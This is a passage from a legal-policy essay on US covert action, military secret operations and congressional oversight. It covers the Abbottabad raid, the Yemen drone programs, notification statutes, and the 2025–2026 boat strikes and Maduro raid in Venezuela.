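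The ban is harder to apply if a senator who knows nothing of the operation later quotes the false story in a debate. Section 3093 doesn't require the CIA to correct him. Its officers probably stay within the ban if they keep quiet, but if they tell other senators that the story is true, they are using the operation to influence Congress. The members who received the finding would know that the story was false, but secrecy rules would prevent them from saying so in public.

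### Secret influence by the armed forces

The military has its own law on secret influence. In December 2019 Congress affirmed that the Secretary of Defense may conduct secret operations "in the information environment", which roughly means attempts to affect what people abroad see and believe. The law, printed as a note to section 397 of Title 10, calls these operations "clandestine" but defines them as ones the government intends not to be apparent or publicly acknowledged, which is close to the definition of covert action. They can take place where there is no fighting, and influence can be their only purpose. The President or the Secretary must authorize them.

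Under the 2019 law, such an operation counts as a traditional military activity, so it needs no finding even if the United States never acknowledges any part of it. The test in the 1991 conference report was much stricter and required an open American role in the overall operation. The Secretary must brief the defense committees every quarter on operations that have already taken place.

Section 3093(f) and the matching rule in Executive Order 12333 don't apply to traditional military activities, because those are not covert action. But section 2241a of Title 10 bars the Defense Department from spending money on propaganda "within the United States" unless a law specifically authorizes it. That forbids a campaign aimed at Americans at home. It is less clear how the section applies to a campaign aimed at foreigners on a website that Americans also use.

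In August 2022 Graphika, a company that studies social networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory described a group of fake accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed. Over about five years, the accounts had spread pro-American messages in Central Asia and the Middle East, often posing as local people or news outlets. Most posts received only a handful of likes or shares, and fewer than a fifth of the accounts had more than 1,000 followers. In September *The Washington Post* reported that Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, had ordered a review of the military's secret information operations. In November Meta linked the accounts on its services to people associated with the American military.

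In June 2024, Reuters reported on a more harmful campaign, in which the military used at least 300 fake Twitter accounts in 2020 and 2021 to make Filipinos distrust Chinese medical aid, including the Sinovac vaccine against Covid-19. The military also told Muslims in other countries that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatin. The Biden administration ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in 2021. After the report, Philippine senators held an inquiry. In July 2024, Reuters described a letter to the Philippine government in which the Pentagon admitted that it had questioned the Sinovac vaccine's safety and effectiveness and had made "missteps".

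Reuters found no evidence that the campaign had targeted Americans. But the accounts were public and on an American website, and millions of Americans have family ties to the Philippines, so some of them may well have seen the posts. Even if section 3093(f) had applied, it would not have prohibited that as long as the effect was incidental. A finding might have made more difference, because the President would have had to decide personally whether discrediting a vaccine during a pandemic was worth the risk, and the intelligence committees would ordinarily have learned of the campaign beforehand.

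### Proposals to narrow domestic intelligence work

The Senate Intelligence Committee's authorization bill for fiscal year 2027, which the committee approved by 14 votes to 3, would set stricter limits on intelligence work inside the United States. Among other things, the bill would:

- apply the 1947 restriction on police powers and internal security functions to the Director of National Intelligence;
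- limit the National Counterterrorism Center, which analyzes terrorist threats, to intelligence on international terrorism;
- require the Homeland Security Department's intelligence office to work only on matters with a foreign intelligence or counterintelligence connection, and stop it from collecting information on Americans;
- narrow the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence.

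Tom Cotton, the committee's chairman, and four other Republicans presented the changes as a response to abuses under President Biden. They objected that the Homeland Security office had analyzed domestic terrorism that had no foreign link and supported the short-lived Disinformation Governance Board, which they saw as an attempt to restrict speech. They also wrote that the counterterrorism center could still help the Trump administration pursue drug cartels, because the government has designated the cartels foreign terrorist organizations. A "foreign connection" can therefore depend partly on whom the executive branch designates.

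These proposals mostly concern watching Americans, which was the problem with CHAOS, and none of them would amend section 3093(f) or the 2019 law. Senator Ron Wyden, who voted against the bill, thought it weakened oversight overall. He warned that the bill would end Senate confirmation of the counterterrorism center's director when the center was already moving into domestic law enforcement. The bill would also end confirmation of the general counsels of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. That could affect the ban on influencing American politics, because these lawyers help interpret it.

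## Special operations forces and the CIA: shared missions and borrowed authority

Since 2001, special operations troops and CIA officers have hunted the same people, often in the same countries. They have also worked under each other's direction, so a military raid can be a CIA covert action, and a CIA officer can spend months serving a military commander. The law permits most of this, but working this way makes it harder to tell whose rules apply to an operation and which congressional committees should be told about it.

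### How the two sides mix

Sometimes the President puts military personnel under the CIA's direction. The CIA supplies the legal authority, in the form of a finding, and the military supplies the people and equipment. Chesney, who collected press accounts of these arrangements, cites a 2011 report that the CIA commanded 30 armed drones over Pakistan while Air Force crews at a base in the United States flew them.

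CIA officers also support military commanders. JSOC brought as many as 100 of them to its headquarters in Balad, Iraq, and sent about 75 of its own officers to agencies in Washington on four-month rotations. Mixed "omega" teams worked in Afghanistan, Iraq and Yemen, wearing civilian clothes and driving Toyota pickups. They looked for informants and could lead a raid if necessary. A senior official who toured Afghanistan reported being unable to tell CIA officers, special forces soldiers and contractors apart.

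Elsewhere, special operations forces and the CIA run separate programs against the same enemy, each under its own orders, as they did with drones in Yemen. The President can then choose which program to use against a particular target.

Lawyers still have to judge each agency's part separately. A CIA officer who helps a commander locate a target, for example, is usually just collecting intelligence.

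### Before 2001

Each side began acquiring the other's skills well before the September 11 attacks. When the military tried to rescue American hostages in Tehran in 1980, its planners found that the CIA could not provide the intelligence and secret logistical help they needed. The following year the Army created a secret unit, the Intelligence Support Activity, to do that work itself. By May 1982 the Pentagon's inspector general had found that the unit lacked proper oversight. Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense and formerly the CIA's second-ranking official, wrote, "We seem to have created our own CIA," and threatened to shut the unit down. It survived under a 1983 charter that allowed it to conduct covert action only in compliance with Executive Order 12333.

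Meanwhile, the CIA was moving toward the use of force. In January 1986, President Reagan signed a finding that reportedly authorized "action teams" to capture or kill terrorists, but many at the agency remained wary of anything that looked like assassination. On September 10, 2001, the National Security Council was still telling the CIA to draft new authorities for lethal covert action.

### Afghanistan and the execute order against al-Qaeda

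A week later President Bush signed the memorandum that let the CIA capture terrorists. According to accounts Chesney cites, it also let the agency kill members of al-Qaeda anywhere in the world. Formally, it amended Reagan's 1986 finding.

CIA officers were the first Americans to enter Afghanistan after the September 11 attacks. Their main task was to prepare the way for the military, and they already had contacts in the Northern Alliance, which was fighting the Taliban government. Gary Schroen, who led the first team, wanted to take a special operations officer with him, but the Pentagon could not decide which unit should lead. The Army's special forces arrived some weeks later, and Schroen called the cooperation that followed "seamless". The CIA also built its own Afghan force, which the journalist Bob Woodward put at 3,000 men. Officials disagreed about whether its main purpose was to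 arrest insurgents or to kill them.

Outside Afghanistan and Iraq the military had less freedom than the CIA. Approval for a single mission could take days, by which time the target might have moved. Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, closed much of this gap with a standing execute order against al-Qaeda's network. *The Washington Post* dated the order to September 2003 and *The New York Times* to the spring of 2004, so they may have described successive versions. It covered 15 to 20 countries and set a different level of approval for each kind of place:

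- In Iraq and Afghanistan, JSOC could kill al-Qaeda targets without asking anyone higher.
- In Somalia, it needed the Secretary's approval.
- In Pakistan and Syria, it needed the President's approval.

The order worked like a broad finding, because senior officials approved whole types of operation in advance. But it required no signed determination by the President, and no statute then required the Pentagon to report each operation to Congress. Robert Gates, who succeeded Rumsfeld, later had the orders rewritten to require the President's approval before lethal action. But the President could discuss types of mission beforehand and delegate the final decision, to avoid losing fleeting targets.

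The order also covered work that resembled traditional CIA covert action, such as psychological operations to confuse or trap al-Qaeda members. JSOC traced terrorist money through banks and sent small teams in civilian clothes to American embassies to help with what it called media and messaging campaigns. The 9/11 Commission noticed the duplication and recommended in 2004 that the Defense Department take over all paramilitary operations. The Pentagon and the CIA advised Bush against it, and the proposal was not adopted.

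### Operational preparation of the environment

Before a raid, someone may have to rent a safe house, test a route or find a reliable driver. The Defense Department calls this operational preparation of the environment. In 2009 the House intelligence committee complained that the department used the label too loosely, and Chesney thinks the committee had a good legal point. The exception for traditional military activities exempts an operation only from the rules on covert action, so if soldiers are collecting intelligence, the department still has to tell the intelligence committees, whatever it calls the work.

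Congress has since defined the label in section 127f of Title 10 as "activities in likely or potential operational areas to set conditions for mission execution". The Secretary of Defense may spend up to $40 million a year on such preparation and on secret arrangements for recovering stranded Americans. In "limited and special circumstances" the money can support foreign forces or individuals. The Secretary can also certify an amount spent without saying what it paid for, and the government's accountants must accept the certificate. The department briefs the defense committees every quarter and sends them an annual report.

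Nearly any country could be a "potential" operational area, so the definition excludes little. However, section 127f does not authorize spending on intelligence, so when the department uses it to pay for a project, it is in effect asserting that the project is not intelligence. This gives the intelligence committees a better argument than they had in 2009. But a soldier who rents a house overlooking a harbor may be preparing for a raid and watching the harbor at the same time. The quarterly briefing goes to the defense committees, so the intelligence committees, which are the most likely to object, may never learn about the house.

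### Two drone programs in Yemen

In November 2002 a CIA drone killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, the senior al-Qaeda figure in Yemen, and the five men traveling with him. Unnamed officials defended the covert action to reporters with the arguments the military would have used, saying that Yemen's government had approved the strike and that the men were combatants in a war.

The United States resumed strikes in Yemen in 2009, and for two years the military seems to have carried out all of them, using manned aircraft, cruise missiles and its own drones. In 2011 the CIA joined in from a new base on the Arabian Peninsula. On September 30 of that year, a group of CIA and military drones, all operating under CIA authority, killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born member of al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch.

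There were practical reasons for bringing in the CIA. It had spare drones, and its drones may more often have carried smaller missiles, which would endanger fewer bystanders. Reporters also pointed to a legal reason. President Ali Abdullah Saleh had given the Yemeni government's permission for the military's strikes, but he was receiving medical treatment in Saudi Arabia and might lose power. The CIA could reportedly continue its strikes without permission. It was already doing so in Pakistan, where targets had often disappeared after American officials asked for consent. In the summer of 2008 Bush decided to tell the Pakistanis about strikes only as they happened, or a few minutes later. The number of CIA strikes there rose from a handful a year to 53 in 2009 and 118 in 2010.

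Where force is concerned, Chesney rejects the suggestion in these reports that Title 50 allows the CIA to break international law. The United Nations Charter forbids a state to use force on another's territory without a justification such as consent or self-defense, and it makes no exception for intelligence agencies. Nothing in Title 50 suggests that Congress meant to create one. He thinks lesser intrusions are different, because Congress could hardly regulate covert action without accepting that it sometimes infringes another country's sovereignty.

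He concludes that the difference almost certainly came from the government's own documents. The execute orders apparently required soldiers to seek a host government's consent in cases where the findings did not require the CIA to do so. If he is right, officials had written the restriction themselves and could avoid it by putting a different agency in charge. They could also have rewritten the order, but that would have relaxed a rule for the whole military to reach a few targets.

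### The raid on Abbottabad

President Obama told CIA director Leon Panetta to make killing or capturing Osama bin Laden the agency's top priority. The search led to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. In May 2011 a team of Navy SEALs from JSOC flew there by helicopter, apparently without Pakistan's knowledge, and killed him. One helicopter crashed at the site. Obama announced the raid on television within hours.

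Panetta later named both himself and JSOC's head, Vice Admiral McRaven, as the commander. Both statements can be true if Panetta meant that he had overall charge and McRaven gave the troops their orders. According to Chesney, operational and tactical command seems to have stayed with JSOC throughout. Panetta's account of the chain of command does not mention the Secretary of Defense.

Panetta called the raid a "Title 50" operation, meaning that it was a covert action. The 2001 memorandum already allowed the CIA to kill al-Qaeda's leaders, so Obama may not have needed a new finding.

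The government's reasons for wanting a covert action are less obvious. Berger (2012), an Army lieutenant colonel, points out in a prize-winning essay on the raid that deniability would have been of little use in most outcomes. If the raid succeeded, Obama would announce it, and if it ended in disaster, the wreckage would reveal American involvement. Washington could have plausibly denied the operation only if the team turned back early. Berger therefore compares the covert label to an insurance policy. Pakistani officials might also have preferred to say that the American military did not formally operate in their country, and the CIA, after a decade of searching, might reasonably have wanted a share of the credit.

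If officials planned all along to announce a success, it is debatable whether the raid met the definition of covert action, because the government apparently intended to hide its role only if the raid was called off. The statute doesn't mention conditional intentions. A cautious lawyer would still have wanted a finding, because an aborted raid might have needed one and the President could not have signed it afterwards. According to Chesney's sources, government lawyers also disagreed about whether the CIA may run such an operation if the government does not intend to deny it.

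The raid would have had a good claim to be a traditional military activity. Military personnel carried it out under McRaven, the United States was openly at war with al-Qaeda, and the President acknowledged the operation. An opponent could have objected that McRaven was taking direction from a civilian agency, or that the open war in Afghanistan did not extend to Pakistan. Obama could have answered the first objection by sending his orders through the Secretary of Defense. The second is harder to answer, but hostilities in Pakistan might still have counted as "anticipated" in the conferees' sense.

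The choice of label would have affected some things much more than others:

- Obama would have approved the raid either way, since the standing execute order reportedly required the President's approval for lethal operations in Pakistan. The covert label added the need for a finding.
- The rules on covert action entitled the intelligence committees, or at least the Gang of Eight, to advance notice in all but exceptional cases. No comparable statute in 2011 required the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of a particular raid.
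- Officials could have discussed a military operation freely. In fact they called this one covert and then released diagrams of the compound and a photograph of the President watching events from the White House.
- The law of war applied under both labels. It binds the United States as a whole, so it makes no difference which agency is in charge or whether the government admits to the operation.

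### Berger's case for the military chain of command

Berger accepts that labeling the raid covert was legal, but he objects to running it through the CIA. In his view, command is a specifically military power that comes with an officer's commission, and disobeying a commander's lawful order is a crime under military law. Under Army regulations, no civilian except the President may exercise command, although the President may do so through the Secretary of Defense. The CIA's director can therefore be in charge of troops but cannot command them. Congress let the intelligence agencies borrow some of the military's intelligence personnel, but not special operations troops.

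Berger is mainly concerned about what happens to captured troops. In war, combatant immunity protects soldiers, but not spies, from prosecution for lawful acts of violence such as killing enemy fighters. Under the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, fighters outside a country's regular forces qualify as prisoners of war only if they meet several conditions, including answering to a responsible commander. Berger fears that SEALs working for the head of the CIA would have had trouble claiming prisoner-of-war status in a Pakistani jail. He would have the military conduct such raids as traditional military activities. If the President insists on a covert action, Berger would keep the Secretary of Defense in the chain of command. He also wants the government to reconsider the 9/11 Commission's proposal.

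Berger's reading of American law is open to question. He infers from the silence of the chain-of-command statute that the Secretary must stay in the chain. That is hard to reconcile with the statute's phrase "unless otherwise directed by the President", which covers the step from the President to the Secretary as well as the one from the Secretary to a commander. Congress also provided that people from other agencies who take part in a covert action may do so under the CIA's rules, so it must have expected the CIA to direct some of them. Berger has a point about military discipline, since it is unclear what offense a sailor would commit by disobeying Panetta. But that hardly mattered in Abbottabad, because the sailors took their orders from McRaven.

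The argument about capture also seems weaker than it first appears. The condition about a responsible commander applies to militias and other irregular groups. Berger notes that members of a country's national forces receive protection automatically, and the SEALs were still in the Navy when Panetta took charge. Chesney's view that the law of war applies regardless of which agency is acting supports the same conclusion, although he was writing about the duties it imposes, not about immunity. Wearing civilian clothes, as the omega teams did, probably endangers a soldier's status much more than an unusual chain of command does.

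The SEALs' likely captor was Pakistan, with which the United States was not at war. Prisoner-of-war rules apply only in an armed conflict between states, and it is arguable whether one raid without Pakistan's consent creates such a conflict. If it does not, Pakistani prosecutors could have charged the SEALs with murder whether the raid was labeled a Title 10 or a Title 50 operation.

Still, Berger's recommendation is a precaution with few drawbacks. The President can assign a covert action to the Defense Department, so he could sign a finding, preserve deniability and notify the intelligence committees while leaving the troops in their normal chain of command. The CIA would lose control of the operation, and Pakistan's government could no longer say that American soldiers had come only under the CIA's authority.

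Berger compares the Abbottabad raid with the rescue of an American citizen in Somalia in early 2012, which the military conducted in secret and then acknowledged. The rescue shows that an operation can be secret without being a covert action. The comparison is less useful for Pakistan, because Somalia's transitional government was friendly and had little power, so a failed raid there would have carried much smaller diplomatic risks.

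### What the military must report now

In December 2013 Congress began to require reports of individual military operations. Under section 130f of Title 10, in the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense must give the defense committees written notice of any "sensitive military operation" within 48 hours after it takes place. The current definition covers these operations:

- lethal or capture operations by the armed forces, or by a foreign partner in coordination with them, that target specific people;
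- operations in self-defense or in defense of foreign partners;
- operations to free someone from hostile foreign forces.

The duty originally applied only outside theaters of major hostilities and had no fixed deadline until 2016. For some years Congress also exempted operations in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq, but it removed that exemption in December 2021. The section now has no geographical limit.

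The definition also excludes secret sabotage that targets nobody and is not defensive. It is unclear whether the words about specific people apply to American operations too, or only to foreign partners' operations. An older version of the section applied them only to partners' operations. If they now apply to both, the Pentagon could argue that it need not report a strike on a group of unidentified fighters, at least if nobody was acting in self-defense.

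The two-day deadline for notifying the defense committees also applies only to operations "conducted under this title", meaning Title 10. The Pentagon could therefore argue that a SEAL raid directed by the CIA does not trigger it. Section 130f partly fills this gap by requiring the Secretary to brief the committees periodically on the personnel and equipment that support operations under the National Security Act. The committees should eventually learn that the CIA has borrowed troops, but perhaps not within two days.

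Two further sections cover payments and other support to foreigners who help American special operations forces. Section 127e allows up to $100 million a year for counterterrorism. The Secretary must notify the defense committees 15 days before support begins or, in extraordinary circumstances, within 48 hours afterwards. The notice must describe the execute orders behind the operation and state whether Congress has authorized force against the group the recipients are fighting, according to the September 2026 text in PolicyRisk's *§127e Support of Special Operations to Combat Terrorism*.

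Section 127d, which Congress added in December 2023, allows up to $20 million a year for irregular warfare, meaning work with local partners that does not involve armed conflict. It also requires 15 days' notice, with no exception for emergencies, and the Secretary must determine each time that the support is not a covert action (U.S. Code). Both programs require the agreement of the American ambassador or other head of the mission, and neither section authorizes covert action.

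The Brennan Center, a policy institute, argues that section 127e and a related law on training foreign forces have enabled hostilities that the government did not disclose to the public, and that officials have used these laws beyond their intended purpose. Notices about these programs go to congressional committees in secret, so a program can comply fully while the public knows nothing about it.

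Section 119 concerns special access programs, which restrict knowledge of a classified project to a short list of people. As Chesney described it in 2012, the Defense Department may not start such a program without notifying the armed services committees and describing the program. If the Secretary decides that including certain information would harm national security, he may give that information only to the chairs and senior minority members. Officials call programs reported this way "waived" programs. This limited notice resembles a Gang of Eight notice, but it concerns the program as a whole, and Chesney doubts that the Department must discuss particular operations in it.

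| Activity | Who approves it | Who in Congress hears | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action (50 U.S.C. 3093) | The President, in a finding | Intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight | Normally before it begins |
| Sensitive military operation (10 U.S.C. 130f) | The section does not specify | Defense committees | Within 48 hours after |
| Support to partners against terrorism (127e) | Secretary of Defense, with the ambassador's agreement | Defense committees | 15 days before, or 48 hours after in extraordinary circumstances |
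| Support to partners in irregular warfare (127d) | Secretary of Defense, with the ambassador's agreement | Defense committees | 15 days before |
| Operational preparation of the environment (127f) | Secretary of Defense, who may delegate spending up to $250,000 | Defense committees | Quarterly briefing and annual report |
| Special access program (119, as of 2012) | Defense Department | Armed services committees; for waived information, their chairs and senior minority members | Before the program starts |

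The military's duties to notify Congress are no longer trivial. If the Pentagon ran a raid like the one on Abbottabad today, it would have to notify four committees in writing within two days after the raid. That would be too late for anyone to advise against it, whereas the intelligence committees can advise against most covert actions before they happen.

### Escaping scrutiny or finding the right people

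The military had no duty to report individual raids to Congress until 2013, while the CIA already faced stricter rules on notice. The operations against bin Laden and al-Awlaki were still carried out under the CIA's authority, which suggests that officials did not choose the agency mainly to avoid Congress. The government seems to have wanted deniability, more freedom from host governments and the use of both military and CIA personnel and aircraft. Chesney thinks practical and diplomatic considerations probably mattered more in such choices, though differences between the military orders and the presidential findings also had some influence.

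Officials who move a strike to the CIA because an execute order requires a foreign government's consent are avoiding a restraint, even if they tell Congress more as a result. They are also choosing a program that the U.S. government may refuse to discuss in public. For years the government would not officially acknowledge the drone strikes in Pakistan, though they were widely known.

The suspicion that officials use labels to escape scrutiny is more plausible for the secret work before a raid. Rumsfeld sent small intelligence teams abroad, sometimes without telling the ambassador or the CIA's local chief. In 2010 the columnist David Ignatius reported that the military was running intelligence activities in Afghanistan, partly through private contractors, that might have required a finding if the CIA had conducted them. Labeling some activities "preparation" kept them from the intelligence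 committees, and the Pentagon had fought in 2003 to keep the military's exemption broad. There is also an innocent explanation, since commanders had long been unhappy with the intelligence the CIA gave them.

Motives are hard to judge from the public record, because most of it comes from unnamed officials at competing agencies and it seldom mentions the options that a President rejected. The defense committees are better placed to find out, since they could ask, whenever the CIA borrows troops, which restriction in the military's orders would have applied if the Pentagon had kept them. A notice under section 127e must already describe the relevant execute orders, but section 130f does not require that information for a raid.

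## Venezuela, 2025–2026: one campaign under several legal authorities

Between September 2025 and January 2026 the Trump administration attacked suspected drug boats, authorized the CIA to act inside Venezuela, and captured the country's leader, Nicolás Maduro. It described these operations variously as armed conflict, covert action and law enforcement, and its duties to Congress changed with the description.

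| Operation | Authority claimed | What the law required it to tell Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on boats, from September 2025 | Armed conflict with drug cartels | War Powers report within 48 hours of entering hostilities; execute orders to the defense committees within 15 days |
| CIA action in Venezuela, confirmed October 15, 2025 | Presidential finding | The finding, to the intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight, normally before the action began |
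| Drone strike on a dock, December 2025 | None stated publicly | If it was covert action, written notice to whoever received the finding, normally in advance |
| Raid on Caracas, January 3, 2026 | The President's constitutional powers, in support of an arrest | Consultation beforehand "in every possible instance"; War Powers report and notice to the defense committees within 48 hours |

### The boat strikes

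By September 20, 2026, the military had killed at least 231 people in 69 strikes, according to CBS News' *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* (2026). The Pentagon announces the strikes, so they need no finding. Special operations commanders were closely involved from the start. Turse reported in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025) that Admiral Frank Bradley consulted JSOC's top lawyer before ordering a second strike on a boat after some people had survived the first.

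In late September 2025, President Trump told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with the cartels. His notice called them "nonstate armed groups" whose actions amounted to an armed attack on the country, according to a *New York Times* article that Reader Supported News republished as *Trump Administration Authorizes Covert CIA Action in Venezuela*.

The defense committees were also entitled to the execute orders themselves. The Senate Armed Services Committee traces this right to the defense authorization acts for fiscal years 2020 and 2025. Fox News reported that on September 23 the committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, and its senior Democrat, Jack Reed, wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth that the department "has not complied with this requirement". Roll Call's *SASC leaders press DOD for legal justification of boat strikes* (2025) reports that they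 wrote again on October 6 and published both letters on October 31. The senators also wanted the legal rationale for the boat strikes and the list of groups the administration had designated as terrorists.

The orders already existed, so the Pentagon could have complied by sending copies. After several briefings, Reed was still asking for the orders and for unedited video of every strike (*Reed Statement on Congressional Investigation of Trump's Boat Strike Campaign*).

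The War Powers Resolution generally requires the President to end hostilities after 60 to 90 days if Congress has not authorized them, and the campaign has also lasted much longer than that. Anderson (2026) notes in *The Law of Deposing Nicolás Maduro* that executive branch lawyers have argued that the limit does not cover limited uses of air power, and have treated intermittent attacks as separate incidents, each with its own time limit. Either argument would fit the boat strikes. Under the second, a President could continue such a campaign indefinitely by leaving gaps between attacks.

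### The finding, and whether an acknowledged operation can be covert

On October 15, a few hours after the *Times* revealed the finding, Trump confirmed that he had authorized the CIA to act in Venezuela. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Confirms Report He Authorized CIA Action in Venezuela* (2025) quotes his two reasons, that Venezuela's leaders had "emptied their prisons" into the United States and that drugs were coming from Venezuela.

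The text of the finding is secret. Straight Arrow News' *Trump signals escalation of US conflict with Venezuela* described it as allowing lethal action, but in the BBC's *How CIA deployment gives Trump no 'limitations' on Venezuela action*, former CIA officer Marc Polymeropoulos said that nobody knew what it was.

Press accounts do not show whether Trump reported the finding to the full intelligence committees or only to the Gang of Eight. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, complained of "no transparency, oversight or apparent guardrails", according to WBHM's *Trump confirms the CIA is conducting covert operations inside Venezuela*. But her committee does not receive findings, so her complaint is not evidence that Trump failed to report this one.

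Members of Congress who received the finding had grounds to question its purpose. Only a small part of the cocaine entering the United States passes through Venezuela, and virtually none of the fentanyl, according to *Will the Intelligence Committees Meet the Challenge of CIA Covert Action*, an article in the online law journal Just Security. Such doubts would not make the finding invalid, because the statute requires an identifiable objective but does not require that the objective be convincing.

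The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, calls an "acknowledged" covert activity an oxymoron. It is one in ordinary English, but under the statute the test is whether the government intends to hide its role in a particular activity. Trump acknowledged only a general permission in October. If the CIA then secretly paid a Venezuelan general to desert, the payment would still be covert action as long as the government meant to conceal it, even though many people would suspect the CIA.

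Trump's confirmation also did not end his duties to the intelligence committees. If it had, a President could avoid those duties by announcing that the CIA was active in a country and refusing to say more.

### The strike on the dock

In late December a drone hit a docking area in Venezuela, in the first known American attack on the country's soil. Trump said in a radio interview on December 26 that the United States had knocked out a "big facility where ships come from". Three days later he told reporters that smugglers loaded boats with drugs there, but would not say whether the military or the CIA had attacked it. CNN reported that it was the CIA, and two anonymous people told the Associated Press the same, according to Michigan Public's *CIA behind strike at Venezuelan dock* (2025). A spokesperson for Special Operations Command, which oversees American operations in the Caribbean, said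 that special operations had given the strike no support, including intelligence.

By December 29, Trump was openly claiming the attack for the United States and withholding only the name of the agency. Hiding the agency is not enough to make an operation covert, because the definition concerns the role of the government as a whole. Whether the strike was a covert action depends on what officials intended when they launched the drone. If they meant to keep the government's role secret and Trump spoke on impulse, it was a covert action despite his later remarks.

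If the president had always planned to announce the dock strike, it doesn't fit the definition of covert action, and the CIA's authority for it is less clear. Government lawyers had already disagreed over the bin Laden raid about whether the agency may run an operation that the government does not intend to deny. A cautious lawyer would have treated the dock strike as covert action and reported it as a significant undertaking under the October finding. It is not publicly known whether anyone did so.

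The Associated Press suggested that Trump "could be calculating" that a CIA strike would face less scrutiny from lawmakers than a military one. It cited no source for this, so the suggestion should be read as conjecture.

On paper, Congress gets earlier notice of a covert action than of a military strike. The members who had received the finding should normally have learned of a first attack on land before it happened.

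In other ways the CIA route attracts less scrutiny. The War Powers Resolution applies to the armed forces, so a strike by a civilian CIA crew arguably triggers neither a War Powers report nor the 60-day limit. That argument is weaker if Air Force crews fly the drones, as they reportedly did over Pakistan. Wicker and Reed would have no military execute order to demand, and the intelligence committees can't publicly discuss what they hear. The Armed Services Committee was already pressing Hegseth for records, so the administration had some reason to prefer reporting to the intelligence committees.

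The President described the attack on the radio, which makes it less likely that he used the CIA to avoid attention. There are also more ordinary explanations for using the agency. It already had the President's authorization, and Maduro might have found it easier to ignore an attack that Washington didn't formally admit. Venezuelan officials had not acknowledged the attack when the Associated Press reported it.

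The evidence that would settle the question is not yet public. *CIA Operations in Venezuela That Are Now Public* (2026) compares the case with older CIA campaigns in Guatemala and Chile, where declassified memoranda eventually showed how the agency organized and paid for its work. For Venezuela, the public record consists of a President's confirmation and press reporting on one strike. The CIA's responsibility for the dock strike is therefore well reported but unconfirmed, and any explanation of why the government chose the CIA is a guess.

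### The raid and the missing consultation

Early on January 3, 2026, special operations troops and federal agents seized Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas and took them to New York to face drug and weapons charges. No Americans died. Attacks on military sites, ports and airports during the operation reportedly killed about 75 people, according to Anderson.

Like the raid that killed bin Laden, this raid depended on surprise and was public within hours, but the administration did not treat it as covert action. Michael Glennon, a law professor at Tufts University, told Jacobson (2026), of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that the raid "simply cannot fit within the law's clear definition". The rules on findings, including the requirement to notify at least the Gang of Eight, therefore did not apply. By custom, presidents have usually told those eight before a major military operation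 anyway.

The War Powers Resolution did apply. It says that, whenever possible, the President "shall consult with Congress" before sending troops into hostilities, but it doesn't say which members he must consult or how long beforehand. Secretary of State Marco Rubio confirmed on the day of the raid that the administration had not told members in advance. Trump said he had been worried about leaks. Republican leaders also said they had received no advance notice, according to Newsday. The administration had at least told Republicans before the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

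The planners expected as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites along the approach, and a leak might have led to American deaths or let Maduro escape. Anderson points out that earlier administrations also read "possible" to allow for speed and secrecy, so Trump has precedents.

Lack of time is a poor excuse, though, because officials had briefed Justice Department lawyers on the plan by December 22, twelve days before the raid. The remaining excuse is secrecy, but the leak of the finding to the *Times* in October is weak evidence that legislators can't keep secrets, because executive branch officials also knew about the finding. For a covert action, the President could have told only the Gang of Eight, and would have had to explain himself later if he told nobody. The War Powers Resolution does not require such an explanation, so the failure to consult Congress has had no formal consequence.

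Trump sent Congress a written report on January 5. It said troops were necessary because Maduro was likely to resist arrest with "extreme violence", and it relied on the President's constitutional powers rather than any statute.

### The Justice Department's opinion and its critics

The Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice the executive branch treats as binding, had finished a 22-page opinion on December 23. The Justice Department published a heavily redacted version on January 13 (Pompilio, 2026, *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*).

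According to the opinion, the President's inherent power to enforce federal law includes arresting fugitives abroad, and he may send troops if an arrest would fail without them. The opinion cites a 1989 opinion that William Barr wrote for the same office to support its position that international law does not limit the President as a matter of domestic law. Under its reasoning, he needs congressional approval only for a "war in the constitutional sense", which depends on the expected nature, scope and duration of the fighting. The lawyers concluded from "how the facts were briefed to us" that he could reasonably decide this operation fell short of war, according to KION.

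This is a respectable argument by the executive branch's own standards. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Operation Absolute Resolve* (2026) adopts it and describes the raid as soldiers enabling federal agents to execute a warrant. Anderson, who does not support the operation, thinks it fits within the very broad power that Presidents have long claimed. The fighting was over in hours, whereas President George H. W. Bush used tens of thousands of troops over several weeks when he removed Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, in 1989 without authorization from Congress. Courts have never fully endorsed this claim of presidential power, but they have seldom been willing to rule on it.

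Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* contains the most detailed criticism. Earlier legal opinions approved sending ground troops to Haiti partly because no bombardment came first, and bombing Libya partly because no ground invasion would follow. The Venezuela plan combined ground troops with bombing. The administration's lawyers admitted that using ground troops weighed in favor of asking Congress for approval and that regime change was "inevitable".

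They also worried that heavy American losses or unrest in Venezuela might lead to a longer war. But officials assured them that there was no contingency plan for either, and the opinion treated this as a reason to think war would not follow. This seems to be the weakest step, since a lack of planning doesn't make a wider war less likely and, if anything, this reasoning rewards officials for not planning.

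The administration's case under international law is weaker. Mike Waltz, its ambassador to the United Nations, invoked the right of self-defense, apparently on the theory that drug trafficking by Maduro's allies was an armed attack. Anderson replies that most Americans who take the drugs buy them willingly, and that smugglers have no interest in killing their customers. The published parts of the opinion do not claim self-defense. They concede that military commanders had not called Maduro a direct or imminent threat to American forces, and that intelligence agencies had trouble corroborating reports that he personally directed the drug trade.

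Executive Functions' *Does It Matter That the Administration Prepared a Legal Opinion on Venezuela?* points out a more general problem, which is that the Office of Legal Counsel answers only the questions the White House asks, on the facts the White House supplies. The December opinion put the legal reasoning in writing, much as a finding records a decision, but no legislator had to see it before the operation.

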